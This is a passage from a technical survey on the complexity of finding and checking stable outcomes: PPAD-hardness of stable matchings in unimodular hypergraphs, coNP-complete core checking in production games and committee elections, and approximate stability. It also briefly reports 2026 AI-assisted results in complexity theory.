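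If all six output students are at home and a students arrive from u, the university needs a + 6 places. It has seven, so everyone fits when a is 0 or 1. When a is 2, the university is one place short and rejects v1, whom it ranks lowest, but v1's reserve takes the place. The same happens when it rejects v2. Since v3 has no reserve, the total falls to seven when v3 is rejected too, which leaves all three of v's students away. When a is 3, the university is two places short, so all three of w's students have to leave as well.

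| Students arriving from u | Value of v | Value of w |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 or undetermined | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 or undetermined |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

Some values can be undetermined because a university that is exactly full can be stable with one or two reserves in place of node students. But in every row, at least one output is 0 or 1, and when u is 0 or 1, both outputs equal u.

A NOR gate uses two universities. The first has nine places, input programmes for the six students of the two input nodes, and seven other programmes, each with a local student who applies nowhere else. The second has three places and the home programmes of the output node w. Three reserves most prefer the first three of the seven programmes, and each has a fallback programme at the second university. The seven programmes prefer their local students to the reserves, but the first university prefers the reserves.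 The second university prefers the reserves to w's students.

If both inputs are 0, nobody arrives at the first university, and all seven local students fit. The reserves therefore go to the second university and fill it. All three of w's students are away, so w is 1.

If either input is 1, at least three students arrive and join the seven local students, so there are at least ten students for nine places. The first university first rejects the local student it ranks lowest, but a reserve takes the vacant place. The same happens in the next two programmes, so the total falls only when the university rejects a fourth local student. By then, all three reserves have left the second university. All of w's students can be at home, so w is 0. At most six students arrive and there are only three reserves, so nine places are always enough for the reserves.

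These descriptions take one gate at a time, but a circuit with loops has no first gate to start from. Csáji's proof therefore starts from any stable assignment and shows, by the same kind of counting, that every gate must satisfy its rule. Any algorithm that finds a stable assignment thus solves Pure-Circuit.

### Hard cases without capacities

When each agent can join only one group, gates cannot count arrivals. Csáji instead represents each node by two students, one for its value and one for the opposite value. The node is 1 if only the first is away, 0 if only the second is away, and undetermined if both are at home or both are away.

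Small gadgets compute AND and OR. In the OR gadget, the output student's home group needs two helpers, each of whom would rather join one of the input students. If either input student is away from home, a helper leaves and the home group cannot form, so the output student is away too. Swapping a node's two students reverses its value, so a NOR gate needs only one AND and one OR.

The PURIFY gate also has to handle undetermined inputs, so Csáji joins two small marriage markets, each with two men and two women. Each market has two stable matchings, one with an output student at home and one with that student away. A man from one market can also pair with a man from the other, and both would prefer this if both output students were at home. Therefore, when both of the input node's students are at home, at least one output student must be away. The gate's connections then ensure that v is 0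 or w is 1. A second copy, with NOT gadgets at its inputs and outputs, handles the case where both input students are away.

The last step is to show that the hypergraph is unimodular. The test uses a graph with a node for each agent and each group, where each agent is linked to the groups they belong to. In the construction, each agent belongs to at most three groups, and each group has at most three members. Under these limits, a theorem of Camion's implies that the hypergraph is unimodular if every cycle without a shortcut has a length divisible by four. The three-player game fails this test because its three players and three pairs form a cycle of length six. A marriage market of two men and two women passes because its cycle has length eight.

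Csáji checks the cycles within each gadget and the paths between its connections, which is enough to guarantee the right lengths in the whole circuit. A single NOT gadget would fail this check, so Csáji reverses values by swapping students and arranges the NOT gadgets so that every path through them passes through two.

Finding a stable matching is PPAD-complete on unimodular hypergraphs, even when no group has more than three members and no agent belongs to more than three groups. The difficulty therefore does not come from fractions.

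The result also answers a possible objection to the hard games of Kintali and colleagues. In those games, the players together may be able to attain a stable point only by dividing their time among overlapping groups, which may be unrealistic. In a unimodular hypergraph, players who can attain a payoff vector this way can also attain it by splitting into separate groups. Finding a stable point is therefore PPAD-hard even in games where all the players together can only split into groups of one, two or three.

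It is still unknown exactly which unimodular hypergraphs, beyond network hypergraphs, make a stable point easy to find. Seymour proved that every totally unimodular matrix can be built from network matrices, their transposes and one exceptional matrix. Csáji leaves open whether the problem is easy when the incidence matrix is the transpose of a network matrix. The problem is also open when agents with capacities stand in a line and each group occupies a continuous stretch of it, though Biró and colleagues have a polynomial-time algorithm for this case when group size is bounded.

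### Kernels in perfect graphs

Csáji's result also settles an older question in graph theory. A graph is perfect if the number of colours needed to give neighbouring vertices different colours equals the size of the largest clique, both in the graph and in every graph obtained by deleting vertices. A ring of five vertices is not perfect, because it needs three colours but its largest clique has two vertices. According to *Revisiting classical results on kernels in digraphs* (2025), Berge and Duchet began to study kernels in perfect graphs in connection with a conjecture about which graphs are perfect.

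In 1996, Boros and Gurvich proved that a perfect graph has a kernel if its edges are directed so that every clique contains a vertex with arrows to all the others in the clique. Aharoni and Holzman later gave a shorter proof based on Scarf's lemma. Neither proof provides a fast way to find the kernel. Pass-Lanneau and colleagues found polynomial-time algorithms for several kinds of perfect graph, including chordal graphs, in which every cycle of four or more vertices has an edge joining two non-consecutive vertices. They left the general problem open.

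The translation used for network hypergraphs turns Csáji's hard hypergraphs into perfect graphs. Finding a kernel in a perfect graph is therefore PPAD-hard, even when no clique has more than three vertices. It is PPAD-complete if the input lists all maximal cliques. Without that list, the problem may lie outside PPAD, as with strong fractional kernels.

Total unimodularity guarantees that a whole-number stable matching exists, but unless all of PPAD is in FP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find one in every unimodular hypergraph. Total unimodularity usually makes problems easy. If each group has a fixed value, for example, linear programming can quickly find the whole-number matching with the highest total value in any unimodular hypergraph. Stability depends on every agent's ranking, so finding a stable matching does not amount to maximising a fixed total.

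## Can anyone check that a proposed compromise is stable?

In most of the hard problems described so far, finding a stable outcome may take a very long time, but checking one is quick because the input lists every coalition that matters. In the three-player game, comparing the payoffs (2, 1, 0) with the three listed pairs is enough to show that {2,3} blocks them. A computer could easily make the million comparisons needed for a list of a million lines.

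Comparing an outcome with the list can be enough to check its stability, even if the list omits some coalitions. Conitzer and Sandholm (2003), in *Complexity of Determining Nonemptiness of the Core*, allow any coalition to split into listed ones, each of which takes one of its listed payoff vectors. If a coalition formed in this way blocks an outcome, each of its listed parts also blocks it.

### When the coalitions are too many to list

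In other games, nearly every coalition can do something useful, but a few rules describe what each one can do. The production games of Martínez Mori and Toriello, which include the bus agency in the first section, are an example. Each player contributes some resources, such as money or staff time. A coalition can produce any combination of goods that its pooled resources allow, and all its members enjoy everything it produces. A player's payoff is linear, meaning that it is the amount of each good times the value the player places on one unit, summed over all the goods.

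With 100 players, 100 goods and one resource, about 10,000 numbers describe the whole game, but there are more than 10^30 coalitions. Each coalition can also mix goods in any proportions, so it has infinitely many payoff vectors.

If nobody places a negative value on any good, the game is balanced and so has a stable point. This is because, much as in Shapley's markets, all the players together can carry out the plans of every coalition in a balanced collection at once, with each plan scaled by its coalition's weight. Here each player also enjoys what the other coalitions' plans produce, which cannot lower the player's payoff.

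The combined plan may not be stable. Suppose two players have one dollar each, and a unit of any good costs a dollar. Each player has a favourite good, worth 1 per unit to that player and nothing to the other. A third good is worth 2/3 per unit to both. Combining the plans they would choose alone gives each player 1, but spending both dollars on the third good gives each of them 4/3.

Negative values can leave the core empty. In another example from Martínez Mori and Toriello, three players have a dollar each and there are two goods. Players 1 and 2 value the goods at 2/3 and 1/3, while player 3 values them at −2/3 and 1/3. Players 1 and 2 can get 4/3 each by spending their two dollars on the first good, so a stable outcome must give at least one of them 4/3. All three players together can give one of them that much only by buying at least one unit of the first good, which leaves player 3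 with 0 or less. But player 3 can get 1/3 by acting alone, so no outcome is stable.

### A matching problem hidden in a production game

Martínez Mori and Toriello proved that deciding whether a given outcome is in the core is coNP-complete, even when all values are non-negative, there is only one resource, and every player contributes one unit of it. They reduced three-dimensional matching, which is NP-complete, to this problem. The input to three-dimensional matching is three sets of n nodes each and a list of m triples, each containing one node from each set. The task is to decide whether some n of the triples form a perfect matching, meaning that together they contain every node exactly once.

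The smallest interesting case has n = 2, with nodes x1, x2, y1, y2, z1 and z2. Consider two lists of three triples:

- *List A:* {x1, y1, z1}, {x1, y2, z2} and {x2, y2, z2}. The first and last triples form a perfect matching.
- *List B:* {x1, y1, z1}, {x1, y2, z2} and {x2, y1, z2}. Every two triples share a node, so there is no perfect matching.

The reduction turns each list into a production game. There is a "node player" for each node and an "edge player" for each triple, so either list gives nine players. Each player has one unit of money. There is one good for each triple, plus a common good that everyone likes mildly, and every good costs one unit of money per unit. The players value the goods as follows:

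| Player and good | Value of one unit | With n = 2 and m = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Node player, good of a triple containing the node | 1/(4n − 1) | 1/7 |
| Node player, good of any other triple | (1/4n) × (1 − 1/(2(n − 1)(4n − 1))) | 13/112 |
| Edge player, good of that player's own triple | n/(4n − 1) | 2/7 |
| Edge player, good of any other triple | 0 | 0 |
| Any player, common good | 1/(3n + m) | 1/9 |

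We check the outcome in which all players spend all their money on the common good. With nine players, each gets 9 × 1/9 = 1.

Under list A, the six node players can form a coalition with the edge players of the two matching triples. They spend four units on each triple's good. Each edge player gets 4 × 2/7 = 8/7. Each node belongs to exactly one of the two triples, so each node player gets 4 × 1/7 + 4 × 13/112 = 29/28. All eight get more than 1, so the coalition blocks. The remaining edge player gets nothing from these two goods and has no reason to join.

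Conversely, any blocking coalition must contain a perfect matching:

1. *The coalition has at least eight members.* It must include a node player, because a unit of money adds at most 1/3 to the edge players' total payoff, so edge players alone cannot average more than 1. A node player gets at most 1/7 from each unit of money and therefore needs the coalition to have more than seven units.
2. *It consists of all six node players and two edge players.* With only six node players available, it needs at least two edge players. All three edge players cannot join, because even nine units of money would give them a total of at most 3, so they could not all get more than 1.
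3. *Every node belongs to one of the two edge players' triples.* If a node belonged to neither, spending all eight units on those triples' goods would give its player only 8 × 13/112 = 13/14. To lift this player above 1, the coalition would have to move more than 8/3 units to the third triple's good. But the two edge players start with a total of 16/7 and lose 2/7 for each unit moved, so moving even one unit would reduce their total to 2.

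The two triples have room for only six nodes, so they contain each node exactly once. Under list B, no coalition can block, so the outcome is stable.

The same argument works for larger n with the general values in the table. If the common good would otherwise be too attractive to node players, the reduction repeats one of the triples until m is large enough. A fast method for checking stability could therefore be used to solve three-dimensional matching and every other problem in NP quickly.

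### Short proofs of instability, but not of stability

Anyone who knows a blocking coalition can prove that an outcome is unstable by naming the members and giving their production plan. Checking this proof takes only some addition and multiplication. Under list A, for example, the proof is a list of eight players and a plan to buy four units of each of two goods.

Someone could prove that an outcome is stable by checking that no coalition has a plan to block it, but with 100 players, going through all the coalitions would take far too long. Checking stability is coNP-complete, so every stable outcome can have a short proof of its stability only if NP = coNP. A long search that finds no blocking coalition doesn't prove stability either, since it may have missed one.

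In practice, one can use integer programming (linear programming with some variables restricted to whole numbers) to search for a coalition whose members would all gain by leaving. Martínez Mori and Toriello use a variable for each player that is 1 if the player joins the coalition and 0 otherwise. The program maximises the smallest gain among the coalition's members, and the outcome is stable exactly when this maximum is 0. Solvers can often find the answer without trying every coalition, but they are not guaranteed to find it quickly.

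Martínez Mori and Toriello point out that this difficulty may leave a public authority unable to tell whether every group will support its plan, and the people affected unable to tell whether they could organise something better. An unstable plan can still fail, because a group may already know of a better alternative, as the downtown bus riders do.

The theorem is about checking a given outcome, whereas the PPAD-completeness result of Kintali and colleagues is about finding one. Neither result implies the other, although Martínez Mori and Toriello call the theorem stronger. A game in which some stable points are hard to recognise may have others that are easy to certify. For example, Owen showed how to use linear programming to compute some core points of production games with transferable payoffs, while Fang and colleagues proved that testing whether an arbitrary point is in the core of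 such a game is coNP-complete.

Martínez Mori and Toriello conjecture that a stronger version of their theorem holds for every stable point of a game without transferable payoffs. They suggest adding a personal good for each player, so that everyone can secure a payoff of 1 on their own. They hope that the outcome giving everyone 1 would then be the only stable point whenever it is stable, but the extra goods complicate the proof. This plan cannot succeed with one resource and equal budgets, because in such games the log-sum rule, which maximises the sum of the logarithms of the payoffs, always selects a stable point that is easy to certify. The conjecture could therefore hold only for games with several resources or unequal budgets.

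The result also implies that, unless P = NP, finding a stable point of a production game is not in PPAD as usually defined, even though Scarf's theorem guarantees that such a point exists. PPAD contains only problems whose answers a computer can check in polynomial time. One could require each answer to include a certificate of stability, but if the conjecture is right, some games would then have no acceptable answer.

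### Checking an elected committee

The same difficulty arises in elections. Suppose n voters each approve some of the candidates and together elect a committee of k. A group of voters is entitled to seats in proportion to its size, one for every n/k voters. A group blocks the committee if it is entitled to enough seats for some other set of candidates, and every member of the group approves more candidates in that set than in the committee.

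*Approval-Based Apportionment* (Brill, Gölz, Peters and colleagues, 2022) proves that checking whether a committee is in the core is coNP-complete. The proof starts from the NP-complete problem of deciding whether k sets from a given list of three-element sets can cover all 3k elements. Each element becomes a voter, and each set becomes a candidate approved by the three voters in it. One extra voter approves all of these candidates and k − 1 others. The committee to be checked consists of those k − 1 others and one candidate whom nobody approves.

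The element voters approve of nobody on this committee, so any set candidate who represents them would be an improvement. But t set candidates represent at most 3t element voters, and with 3k + 1 voters in total, 3t voters are entitled to slightly fewer than t seats. A blocking group must therefore include the special voter, who already approves of k − 1 committee members and will join only to get k approved members. A group can claim k seats only if it includes every voter, so every element voter must gain too. A blocking group exists exactly when k sets cover all the elements.

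Finding a stable committee can be easy even when checking one is hard. Brill and colleagues also consider elections in which voters approve parties, each of which can take any number of seats. Their polynomial-time algorithm finds a stable committee for every such election, although checking an arbitrary committee remains coNP-complete. The algorithm only has to produce one committee that is provably stable, whereas an auditor has to check whatever committee the authorities chose.

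*Auditing for Core Stability in Participatory Budgeting* (Munagala, Shen and Wang, 2022) shows that checking whether a committee is stable is NP-hard, even when no voter approves more than six candidates and no candidate has more than two supporters. The paper measures how close a committee is to stability by the smallest fraction of its entitlement with which some group could still block. This fraction is hard even to approximate, since it is NP-hard to distinguish committees for which it is at most about 0.73 from those for which it is at least a value just below 1. The paper also gives a fast algorithm for estimating the fraction, but the error factor can grow with the logarithm of the number of voters or candidates, whichever is smaller.

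Instead of testing core stability directly, an auditor can test a stronger condition. *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* (Becker, Greger and Peters, 2026) defines one that can be checked with linear programming. A committee that meets this condition must be stable, but one that fails it may still be stable.

### Does a stable point exist at all?

Without balancedness, a game may have no stable point. *The Core of Approval-Based Committee Elections with Few Seats* (2025) notes that even in committee elections, the core can be empty if voters assign different values to candidates instead of simply approving them. One must then decide whether a stable point exists, and how hard this is depends on how the input describes the game.

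With listed coalitions, the question is NP-complete. Conitzer and Sandholm prove this for games in which all the players together can only split into listed coalitions. Their proof uses the three-player game from the first section, without the extra outcome (1, 1, 1). Players x, y and z keep their circular preferences, but a fourth player w can stabilise them by joining them in a group that gives each member 3. The other players are the elements of a covering problem, and each three-element set in that problem is a coalition that gives each member 2. Any element can also pair with w, in which case the element gets 1 and w gets 4.

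If some of the sets cover every element exactly once, every element can get 2 and none wants to pair with w. The group of four then stays together, and the outcome is stable. Otherwise, at least one element gets 0 unless it pairs with w, who leaves the group of four because it prefers 4 to 3. Without w, any agreement among x, y and z breaks down because some of them can do better by regrouping, so the core is empty.

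This difficulty comes from working out what the players can achieve together. If the input also lists every outcome available to the whole group, one can check each against the coalitions. But Conitzer and Sandholm show that the question becomes NP-complete again if the whole group can share a known total however it likes while smaller coalitions cannot transfer payoffs. This might happen if only the whole group can maintain an institution that enforces payments.

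In the listed format, a stable outcome is itself a short proof that the core is non-empty. With a compact description, checking an outcome may be as hard as deciding whether the core is non-empty. That decision then has two layers, since there must be an outcome such that no coalition has a better plan. Problems of this form belong to a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which contains both NP and coNP. No fast method is known for the hardest problems in Σ₂ᵖ, even on a machine that could solve any NP problem instantly.

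*Infeasibility Certificates and the Complexity of the Core in Coalitional Games* (Malizia, Palopoli and Scarcello, 2007) proves that deciding whether the core is non-empty is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for games without transferable payoffs in a compact format based on marginal contribution nets, which are lists of rules that assign payoffs when particular players are present. In hedonic games, players care only about who is in their own group. Woeginger proved that deciding whether a stable partition exists is also Σ₂ᵖ-complete for additive hedonic games, in which each player gives every other player a score, which may be negative, and values a group at the sum of its members' scores. *Precise Complexity of the Core in Dichotomous and Additive Hedonic Games* (2015) shows that this remains true even if any two players give each other the same score and most scores are zero. *Fractional Hedonic Games* (2017)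 proves a similar result for games in which players divide the sum by the size of the group.

Games with transferable payoffs are easier in this respect, because an empty core has a short proof. Suppose three players can share 4 in total, but any two can get 3 on their own. In a stable outcome, each pair would need at least 3. Adding these three minimums counts every player twice, so the total would have to be at least 4.5, which is more than the 4 available. *On the Complexity of Core, Kernel, and Bargaining Set* (2008) shows that whenever the core is empty, at most n coalitions are enough to prove it in this way, where n is the number of players. If each coalition's worth is easy to compute, deciding whether the core is non-empty is therefore in coNP.

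This kind of proof relies on each coalition imposing a single linear condition. When payoffs are not transferable, a coalition is satisfied if any one of its members has enough, so a proof that the core is empty may have to rule out every combination of satisfied members. *Non-Transferable Utility Coalitional Games via Mixed-Integer Linear Constraints* (2014) shows that adding constraints on how players can share payoffs in compactly described games raises the complexity of deciding whether the core is non-empty from coNP to Σ₂ᵖ.

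## How firm is the barrier, and does an approximate answer avoid it?

PPAD-completeness is a barrier only if some problem in PPAD has no polynomial-time algorithm, and nobody has proved that such a problem exists. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP. If P equalled NP, we could build a solution to any total search problem digit by digit, checking at each step whether some solution begins with the digits chosen so far, and all of PPAD would be in FP. But PPAD could be in FP even if P ≠ NP, so a fast algorithm for stable points would be less surprising than one for an NP-complete problem. Nobody expects a proof that finding a stable point is NP-hard, since that would imply NP = coNP, so the evidence for hardness has to come from elsewhere.

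### Failed attempts and black boxes

For more than sixty years, researchers have looked for a fast way to compute Nash equilibria, but their polynomial-time algorithms find only rough approximations. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* that when all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the best such algorithm for two players guarantees only that neither can gain more than about 0.31 by deviating. For three players, the best guarantee is about 0.5.

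A fast algorithm for PPAD would also solve problems that other researchers have attacked independently. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (Batziou, Hollender and colleagues, 2026) mentions parity games, mean-payoff games and simple stochastic games, which are all played on graphs. All three reduce to finding a fixed point of a monotone function on a grid. This task, called the Tarski problem, belongs to PPAD.

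Any algorithm that treats the program in an END-OF-LINE problem as a black box, running it without reading its code, provably needs exponential time in the worst case. An opponent can force this by inventing the graph while answering the algorithm's questions. If the algorithm asks about the last node on the path so far, the opponent names a fresh node, one not yet mentioned, as the next; if it asks about a fresh node, the opponent replies that the node is isolated. No answer reveals an end while fresh nodes remain, and each answer uses up at most one. With nodes labelled by 200 binary digits, the algorithm therefore needs more than 10^60 questions.

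*TFNP in the Random Oracle Model* (2026) extends this kind of bound from graphs chosen by an opponent to random data. In its PPAD problem, points receive random labels and certain sets of points are listed. The task is to find a listed set, other than one trivial set, in which no label occurs exactly once. An algorithm that looks up only polynomially many labels almost always fails.

These bounds do not cover algorithms that read the code, and an algorithm given a balanced game in the list format can inspect the whole game, including every coalition.

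### Hardness from cryptography

Cryptography provides evidence about algorithms that read the code. Some cryptographic schemes rely on long computations that seem to have no shortcut. For example, iterated squaring repeats two steps a huge number of times: square a number, then keep the remainder after dividing by the product of two large secret primes. Nobody knows how to find the final number without the primes much faster than by doing every step.

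To turn this into an END-OF-LINE problem, we let each node contain one intermediate number and draw an arrow to the node containing the next number. The end of the path then contains the final number. But strings with wrong intermediate numbers would also form paths, and the ends of those paths would be useless answers. So each node also contains a short proof that its number is correct, and the program isolates any node whose proof fails. The program must also be able to step backwards along the path. This is hard because the steps use squaring, so the nodes keep some earlier numbers as checkpoints.

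Bitansky, Paneth and Rosen used this approach in 2015, but they had to assume that programs can be scrambled so that their code reveals almost nothing about how they work. According to Batziou and colleagues, later papers rely on more standard assumptions. One is that Learning with Errors, the problem of recovering hidden numbers from linear equations with small random errors, takes close to exponential time to solve. Much quantum-resistant encryption depends on this problem being hard. In 2026, Choudhuri obtained hard PPAD problems from another lattice problem, Short Integer Solution, the problem of finding a combination of random vectors with small whole-number coefficients that cancels out.

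A polynomial-time algorithm for stable points would contradict all these assumptions. The hardness even extends to a subclass of PPAD in which the graph has only one path and a counter rises at every step. Still, each assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP, so any of them could be false while NP-complete problems remain hard.

### What changed in 2026

As of December 2026, nobody has proved whether PPAD is contained in FP. A related conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, states that 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about logical formulas, takes time exponential in the number of variables. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that on 26 October OpenAI announced a disproof by an internal AI system, with a version in the proof-checking language Lean. Deng and colleagues also cite a preprint in which Anthropic's Claude reports a refutation.

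Under the corresponding hypothesis for PPAD, called PPAD-ETH, solving END-OF-LINE takes roughly 2^n time, where n is the length of the program. Deng and colleagues point out that the new 3-SAT algorithms do not directly contradict it. The algorithms reduce the exponent only by powers of log n, which PPAD-ETH already allows for, and they are still far from running in polynomial time. But researchers had looked for a refutation of the 3-SAT hypothesis for about 25 years before OpenAI's announcement, which is a reason to give less weight to their failure to find fast algorithms for PPAD.

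Another result from 2026 points towards hardness. Batziou and colleagues proved that the Tarski problem has no polynomial-time algorithm if any of several cryptographic assumptions holds. Black-box bounds had left open whether an algorithm could do better by reading the function's code. The proof started from a complicated reduction that ChatGPT found.

### Three ways to relax stability

If exact stable points are out of reach, we might settle for approximate ones. There are three common ways to define them:

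1. *Small errors in the weights.* A fractional matching is ε-stable if every hyperedge contains an agent with at least 1 − ε of its weight on hyperedges it likes at least as much.
2. *A margin for defectors.* A payoff vector is in the ε-core if N can attain it and no coalition can give every member a gain of more than ε.
3. *Changes to the constraints.* The outcome is exactly stable, but for a slightly different problem, such as one in which some hospitals have an extra place.

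A small error in the weights can cause a large error in the payoffs. In the three-player game of the first section, the exact solution gives each pair weight 1/2. If we reduce the weight of {1,2} to 0.49, every pair still has a member with at least 0.99 of its weight on pairs it likes at least as much, so the matching is 0.01-stable. Players 1 and 2 now each spend 1% of their time alone, where they get 0. The definition of balancedness uses only payoffs that every coalition in the timetable can provide to its members, so the payoffs fall from (1, 1, 1) to (0, 0, 1). The pair {1,2} can then block by giving player 1 a payoff of 2 and player 2 a payoff of 1.

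### How small does the error have to be?

A fully polynomial-time approximation scheme is an algorithm that accepts any ε above 0 and runs in time polynomial in both the input length and 1/ε. Kintali and colleagues proved that no such scheme exists for stable points or the other problems they studied unless PPAD is in FP. They proved this by showing that approximate equilibria of preference games are PPAD-hard to find when ε shrinks as the inverse of some polynomial in the number of players. A fully polynomial scheme would run in polynomial time for such an ε.

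The proof for exact equilibria does not extend directly to approximate ones. In 3-D BROUWER, each of the three coordinates has n binary digits, so an error of more than about 2^−n can corrupt the last digit. Kintali and colleagues therefore use a version with n dimensions but only nine positions along each. Each coordinate needs only a few digits, so errors much larger than 2^−n do no harm.

Errors in the gadgets also accumulate, and a long circuit could contain thousands of them. With tolerance ε, a COPY gadget can be off by 2ε, a SUM gadget by 3ε and a HALF gadget by 4ε. Kintali and colleagues prevent this accumulation by following each logical step with a comparison gadget, which compares the result with 1/2 and pushes it back close to 0 or 1.

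This does not rule out an algorithm that runs in polynomial time for each fixed ε, such as 0.01, but slows down sharply as ε shrinks. Generalized circuits are loops of gates much like these gadgets. In *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits*, Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos (2026) found that approximating the gates' values is PPAD-complete for every constant ε below 1/6 and possible in polynomial time for every constant ε of 1/6 or more.

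Fractional stable matching is also PPAD-hard for some constant ε. We can show this by reducing from Pure-Circuit instead of BROUWER. Each Pure-Circuit gate takes a fixed number of preference-game gadgets, so its total error is at most a fixed multiple of ε. If we read self-weights of at most 0.1 as 0 and those of at least 0.9 as 1, every gate still works when ε is a small enough constant.

The translation from preference games to hypergraphs at most doubles the error when at most two players rank any given player above themselves. Suppose player k could put more than 2ε of extra weight on a player i whom k ranks above itself. At most two of i's hyperedges omit k, so one of them, G, has weight above ε. Adding k to G makes a larger hyperedge, and ε-stability requires some member of it to have at least 1 − ε of its weight on hyperedges it likes at least as much. No member of G meets this requirement,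 because each has more than ε of its weight on G, which it likes less than the larger hyperedge. So k must meet it, which means k already has at least 1 − ε of its weight on players it likes at least as much as i. An ε-stable matching therefore gives a 2ε-equilibrium of the preference game.

This argument does not establish how large the constant can be, and nobody seems to have published a threshold for this problem like the 1/6 threshold for generalized circuits.

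### Why a margin may not help in the core

For the core, the payoffs in the hard cases can all be whole numbers from 0 to 3. No agent belongs to more than three groups in the hard hypergraphs that Csáji constructed, so payoffs stay in this range if they are again positions in each agent's ranking.

If we take a point in the ε-core for some ε below 1 and round each payoff up to a whole number, N can still attain the result, because every coalition offers only whole numbers. If a coalition could block the rounded vector, each member would gain at least 1, and so more than ε over the original vector. This would contradict the original point being in the ε-core, so the rounded vector is exactly stable. Rescaling the payoffs to run from 0 to 1 shows that finding a point in the ε-core is PPAD-hard for every constant ε below 1/3.

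A proportional margin does not help either. If the three payoffs are 1, 1,000 and 1,000,000, the same rounding works even if a coalition blocks only when every member's payoff would grow by a factor of more than 500.

If PPAD-ETH holds, two-player Nash equilibria are easier to approximate than the core. For any constant ε, checking strategies that randomise evenly over a small number of actions is enough, and this takes about N^(log N) steps for a payoff table of length N. An algorithm this fast for the ε-core with ε below 1/3 would solve every problem in PPAD almost as quickly, which PPAD-ETH rules out.

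### The scale of payoffs

The number 1/3 depends on writing the rankings as evenly spaced payoffs. Suppose an agent gets 1 from its first choice, 0.99 from its second, 0.98 from its third and 0 alone. The rankings and stable matchings stay the same, but a margin of 0.05 makes the problem trivial. We can choose disjoint groups in any order until every remaining group has a member who is already in a chosen group. That member could gain at most 0.02 by leaving, which is less than the margin, so no coalition blocks.

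A margin is meaningful only if the payoffs measure a quantity such as money or hours. If each player's payoffs have a different unit, each player needs a separate margin.

The scale matters in another way when a payoff is an average over a player's time. The hardness proof in *On the Existence and Complexity of Core-Stable Data Exchanges* starts from ε-stable fractional matching, so it needs payoffs that force players to spend nearly all their time in good groups. For ε = 0.01, a player's three groups could be worth 10,000, 9,999 and 9,900. The player can then average 9,999 only by spending at most 1% of its time in the third group. But a player who spends all its time in the second group would gain only 1 by moving to the first. If approximate stability ignored gains of that size, one ten-thousandth of the highest payoff, it would no longer distinguish first choices from second choices,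 and the proof would fail. The paper proves hardness only for exact stability, and its algorithm finds only approximately stable exchanges.

### Letting a few coalitions object

An organiser might also accept an outcome that a few coalitions would block. The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, which Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein proposed in 2016, is relevant to whether such an outcome is easier to find. As *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) states it for generalized circuits, the conjecture is that for some constants τ and γ above 0, it is PPAD-hard to find values that satisfy all but a fraction γ of the gates, even if each satisfied gate may have an error of τ. *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (2026) proves that the conjecture is equivalent to a version for Pure-Circuit.

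In 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of the conjecture in a strong form, where the reduction from END-OF-LINE enlarges the problem only slightly. In *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland–Zeckhauser Models*, Panageas, Shein and colleagues (2026) apply the conjecture to a market in which N people spend equal amounts of artificial money on chances of receiving N goods. They prove without the conjecture that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete if the permitted error is a small constant divided by N. With a larger error, many buyers could each misspend a little money and together disrupt a crucial part of the construction. If the conjecture holds, the proof still works when a few parts are disrupted, so the problem is PPAD-hard even for a constant error.

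The same reasoning applies to coalitions. In the games that come from circuits, each gate becomes a fixed number of coalitions, and a blocking coalition can disrupt only a fixed number of gates. If the conjecture holds, it is PPAD-hard to find a payoff vector accepted by all but some small constant fraction of the listed coalitions. If PPAD-ETH is also true, the conjecture's strong form implies that finding one takes time nearly exponential in the length of the list.

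This fraction cannot be very large in the circuits themselves, because Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos give polynomial-time algorithms for generalized circuits when more than 1/5 of the gates may fail, and for a version of Pure-Circuit when more than 1/8 may fail. Some relaxations make committees and budgets easier to choose, such as requiring a blocking group to be larger than usual, and the next section covers these.

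### Changing the capacities

Couples in job markets for doctors often want two posts near each other, which can mean that no stable matching exists. Suppose hospitals 1 and 2 have one place each. Ann and Bob are a couple who will accept only Ann at hospital 1 and Bob at hospital 2. Carol is single and prefers hospital 1 to hospital 2. Hospital 1 prefers Ann to Carol, and hospital 2 prefers Carol to Bob.

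| Who has a place | What blocks the matching |
|---|---|
| Ann and Bob | Carol and hospital 2, which prefers Carol to Bob |
| Carol at hospital 2 | Carol and hospital 1, which has an empty place |
| Carol at hospital 1 | Ann and Bob, since hospital 1 prefers Ann and hospital 2 is empty |

One extra place at hospital 2 solves the problem. The couple takes its two posts, and Carol joins Bob at hospital 2. Carol still prefers hospital 1, but hospital 1 prefers Ann.

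Nguyen and Vohra proved in 2018 that, for every market with couples, one can obtain a stable matching by changing each hospital's capacity by at most two. The total number of places never falls, and it rises by at most four.

One way to get an approximate answer is to take a fractional stable solution from Scarf's lemma and round its weights to 0 or 1. *Near-Feasible Solutions to Complex Stable Matching Problems* (Csáji, 2025) extends this method to hypergraphs in which agents have capacities. If the largest group has ℓ members, a stable solution with weights of 0 or 1 can be reached by changing each agent's capacity by at most ℓ − 1, and the total capacity rises by at most ℓ − 1.

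Rounding preserves stability if weights of 0 stay at 0, weights of 1 stay at 1, and each full agent's capacity changes to the number of groups it ends up in. In the fractional solution, every group with weight below 1 has a member that is full and has no weight on any group it likes less. After rounding, that member is still full and belongs only to groups that already had positive weight, so it still has no reason to accept a group whose weight is now 0.

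The remaining task is to round without changing any capacity too much. After making every agent full by adding one-person groups as last choices, the algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Fix every weight that is already 0 or 1.
2. Find an agent with at most ℓ fractional groups, meaning groups whose weight is strictly between 0 and 1, and drop that agent's capacity constraint.
3. Use linear programming to move to a corner of the region that the remaining constraints allow.

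When the algorithm drops an agent's constraint, the weights of that agent's ℓ fractional groups add up to a whole number, because the agent's capacity and other weights are whole numbers. This sum is between 1 and ℓ − 1. Any number of these groups, from none to all ℓ, may eventually form, so the agent's capacity changes by at most ℓ − 1.

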